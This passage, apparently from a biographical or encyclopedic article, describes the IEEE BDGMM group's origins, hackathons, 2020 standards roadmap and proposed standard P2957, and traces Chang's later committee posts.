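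The group's main report, IEEE's *Big Data Governance and Metadata Management* (2020), uses healthcare fraud to illustrate the problem. An investigator looking for false claims needs records from hospitals and insurers, which name and structure their data differently. Units also vary, with American hospitals recording temperatures in Fahrenheit and British ones in Celsius. Similarly, if one city agency identifies a car by its licence plate and another by its manufacturer's number, a program can't tell that two records are about the same car. A person can usually resolve these differences by reading the documentation, but has to start again with every new dataset.

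Very large datasets are harder to share because copying them can take too long to be useful. The owner then has to decide which parts to let others query. The group's charter, IEEE's *Big Data Governance and Metadata Management Industry Connections Activity Initiation Document (ICAID)* (2020), gives the example of a flood. Rescuers might quickly need just a few fields from each of three repositories, one with locations, another with population details and a third with food and water supplies.

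BDGMM grew out of two IEEE workshops. At the first, held at NIST's headquarters in Maryland on 2 November 2015, participants looked for areas where data technologies needed standards. The second, in Washington on 5 December 2016, led to the proposal for the group. Chang, Daneshmand and Powell (2017) presented the group's plans that September in *IEEE Big Data Governance and Metadata Management (BDGMM)*. Chang was chair, Mahmoud Daneshmand of the Stevens Institute of Technology was vice-chair, and Allison Powell of the Corporation for National Research Initiatives (CNRI) was secretary. CNRI had created the Handle System, the technology behind the DOI numbers on academic papers, and permanent identifiers of this kind became central to the group's plans.

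BDGMM could propose standards but not issue them. Its members took part as individuals, with one vote each. By early 2020 its roster had more than 175 people, though its 2020 report lists only 26 contributors.

According to the IEEE charter, the NIST big data volumes went to the ISO/IEC working group and served as the foundation for its vocabulary and reference architecture. This is stronger evidence of NIST's influence than the similar wording of the NIST and ISO/IEC texts. But Chang was the charter's contact person, so the account may be his own.

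### The hackathons

A hackathon is a short event at which teams compete to build something, usually software. NIST's *IEEE Big Data* (2019) lists four BDGMM events, and the group's report gives the attendance and prizes:

| Event | Hackathon participants | Workshop attendance | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, December 2017 | 8, in 7 teams | 30+ | $4,000 |
| Berlin, March 2018 | 9, in 5 teams | 20+ | €3,500 |
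| Tokyo, July 2018 | 24, in 7 teams | none listed | $900 |
| Seattle, December 2018 | 35+, in 8 teams | 30+ | $6,000 |

The first two events were tiny. In Boston, at least six of the seven "teams" must have had only one member. The Berlin event ran alongside a meeting of the Research Data Alliance, an international group that promotes data sharing (EOSC-hub's *IEEE Workshop on Big Data Governance and Metadata and Management (BDGMM 2018)*). Even so, the organiser of a track on metadata for the social sciences cancelled it because it attracted too few people (CLARIN's *metadata hackathon and workshop*).

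In Tokyo the teams had 24 hours to devise a way of cross-referencing datasets and then analyse the combined data with statistics or machine learning. According to the event's web page, IEEE COMPSAC's *Hackathon*, teams had at most four members, who brought their own laptops and could not use remote computers. The contest was therefore much more about the variety of data than their volume.

The call for papers for a related workshop, IEEE COMPSAC's *BDGMM*, gives the example of a health researcher who wants to know how a particular gene is linked to a disease of the heart muscle. She can search the databases she knows, but others probably hold relevant data too. The organisers asked whether a single search could cover them all, and how she would know that the results were related to her study.

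The Seattle hackathon had a second track, on whether video games improve mental skills, with data hosted on IEEE's repository, DataPort (IEEE Brain's *IEEE Hackathon at IEEE Big Data Governance and Metadata and Management Workshop* (2018)). Gazzaley invited teams to analyse data collected six years after a study of the game NeuroRacer (*IEEE Brain Data Bank Hackathon at the 2018 IEEE Big Data Conference* (2018)). This task seems closer to ordinary data analysis than to the problem BDGMM was set up to solve.

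The group's report gives no technical results from the hackathons, and a chapter it refers to, on lessons from the events, is missing from the published version. Two proposed hackathon topics became case studies in the report, including one on healthcare fraud that Chang had proposed in 2017.

### The 2020 roadmap

The report came out in July 2020 as a "standards roadmap", meant to show IEEE which standards were missing. It is a white paper, not an IEEE standard.

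The group collected nine case studies, on subjects from cancer treatment to cooking recipes and 3D printing. It extracted more than 87 specific requirements from them and condensed these into 26 general ones. For example, a system should:

- let users sign a data release agreement before they get access
- keep track of revisions to a dataset
- provide an online definition of every field
- cope with any unit of measurement
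- give each field a unique identifier, so that a program can match it across datasets

The extraction was not very careful. The requirements for smart cities, a case about traffic and air quality sensors, include a dictionary for genetic data "across all genomic cancer research data", evidently copied from the cancer case. This weakens the roadmap's claim to have derived its general requirements from a broad range of fields, though needs such as clear definitions and units are plausible enough without that evidence.

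Next, the group compared six existing or proposed systems, including a cancer research network and a Japanese scheme for trading data. It summarized their common features as three operations. A user *discovers* relevant datasets through a shared catalogue, then *maps* them by finding others with the same or similar data models, and finally *accesses* the data.

The group found existing standards for much of the supporting infrastructure, such as secure connections, metadata registries and permanent identifiers. Its table of standards lists only "TBD" (to be determined) for discovering, mapping and accessing, which were the whole focus of the project. This may well be the most important finding in the roadmap, but it could mean either that no suitable standard existed or that the group hadn't finished looking.

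IEEE's recommendations therefore include a standard interface to company data catalogues that people and programs can use, linked registries of metadata and data types, and a way to retrieve individual records whether they are stored or still arriving. The group also wanted a model for mapping one dataset's structure onto another's, and an identifier service that could answer huge numbers of requests within milliseconds. Most of the recommendations begin "Adopt/develop", which leaves open whether IEEE should write something new or use what already existed.

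The roadmap is weaker on governance, despite the group's name. It assumes that an organisation's managers already support the work and have agreed who is responsible for what, which can be the hardest part in practice. According to one of the case studies, several companies may own the sensors in a network, so it is unclear who owns the combined data, and sensors that are harmless individually may reveal personal information when someone combines their readings. The recommendations include security controls and automatic triggers for privacy problems, but these don't settle who has the right to decide.

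### The proposed standard, P2957

On 24 September 2020 IEEE authorised a project to write a standard, P2957, based on the roadmap. IEEE describes the standard as a reference architecture that uses persistent identifiers to support a metadata registry, a data type registry and services that convert values.

Suppose a researcher wants to study fever using records from hospitals in Boston and London. The Boston data list one patient's "temp" as 101.3, in Fahrenheit, and the London data list another's "body_temp" as 38.5, in Celsius. The two patients have the same temperature, but a program that simply merged the columns would calculate an average of 69.9. If it flagged every reading above 38 as a fever, it would flag all the Boston patients, including the healthy ones.

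**Persistent identifiers** are permanent names for digital objects. An ordinary web link breaks if the hospital moves its file to another server. With a persistent identifier, the researcher's program looks up the file's current location through a "resolver" service. This works only if someone at the hospital updates the resolver's record after the move. Datasets, single records, fields and data types can all have persistent identifiers.

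**The metadata registry** is for finding data. Each hospital registers a description of its dataset in a format that programs can read. The researcher searches for patients' body temperatures and gets the identifiers of both datasets, even though the hospitals gave their columns different names.

**The data type registry** lets her interpret what she has found. The Boston column carries a type identifier, which her program looks up to retrieve a description of the values as body temperatures in Fahrenheit. The London column's identifier leads to a type for Celsius. IEEE calls this format "machine-actionable", meaning a program can act on the description without a person interpreting it first.

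**The conversion services** change values from one type to another. The program sends the Boston readings to a service that applies the usual formula:

C = (F − 32) × 5/9 = (101.3 − 32) × 5/9 = 38.5

The two columns now agree, and the researcher can analyse them together without having read either hospital's documentation.

Temperature is an easy case because an exact formula exists. Converting a licence plate to a manufacturer's number requires a table linking the two, and that table may be confidential. If Boston nurses used ear thermometers and London nurses used oral ones, the converted readings might still not be comparable, and the program could detect this only if the hospitals had recorded the method. The architecture also wouldn't detect that a hospital had registered its column under the wrong type. It has each provider describe the data instead of each user, which is efficient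 if many people reuse the data but means more work for the provider.

In 2005, Chang proposed rewriting the descriptions of songs and photographs in a single scheme, MPEG-7. Under P2957, organisations could instead keep their own schemes and use shared registries to translate between them. This is probably more realistic, since hospitals are unlikely to rebuild their databases for someone else's research.

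The design of P2957 came largely from NIST. The standard's official scope repeats, almost word for word, the roadmap's description of NIST's Common Access Platform, which Chang presented to BDGMM in 2017. He also proposed its first working draft, according to the agenda of the working group's first meeting, on 10 March 2021 (IEEE (2021)). His technical contribution is therefore much clearer here than in the ISO/IEC standards, although NIST colleagues may have helped design the platform.

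Chang chaired that first meeting, and the group planned to meet roughly every two weeks until late September 2021. In June 2026, after almost six years, IEEE still listed P2957 as an active project, though that status doesn't show that anyone was still working on it. IEEE listed no approved standard from the group, and the project page gave no date for a draft, a ballot or the expiry of the authorisation. The chair by then was Mark Underwood, who had co-chaired the security and privacy subgroup at NIST.

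### Chang's last recorded posts

A list of committee seats from NIST (2022), dated 11 October 2022, shows Chang in five other IEEE activities:

- the Computer Society's Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee
- the Communications Society's technical committee on big data
- DataPort
- the Digital Reality Initiative
- the Future Directions Committee

The list shows no leadership post for him in any of them. It also includes his membership in Research Data Alliance groups on data type registries and persistent identifiers, which P2957 relies on. The list is probably incomplete, because it omits BDGMM and P2957.

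The same list names Chang as convenor of the ISO/IEC working group on data, WG 2. If the list was up to date, he left that post between October 2022 and April 2023.

NIST's biography of Chang, last updated on 20 December 2022, still describes him as Digital Data Advisor, convenor of WG 2 and chair of BDGMM. However, it calls WG 2 the "Working Group on Big Data", a name that SC 42 dropped in April 2020, so NIST may have updated other parts of the page without checking his positions. The October list is better evidence that he was still at NIST in late 2022.

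By 18 March 2025 NIST had changed its description of its role in BDGMM, saying that it "chaired and continues to participate" in the group. This is consistent with Underwood having taken over as chair, but neither man is named on the page. Chang may have given up the chair and stayed at NIST, or left the agency while colleagues continued to participate. His current employment is uncertain, and his last recorded post at NIST is Digital Data Advisor, as of December 2022.
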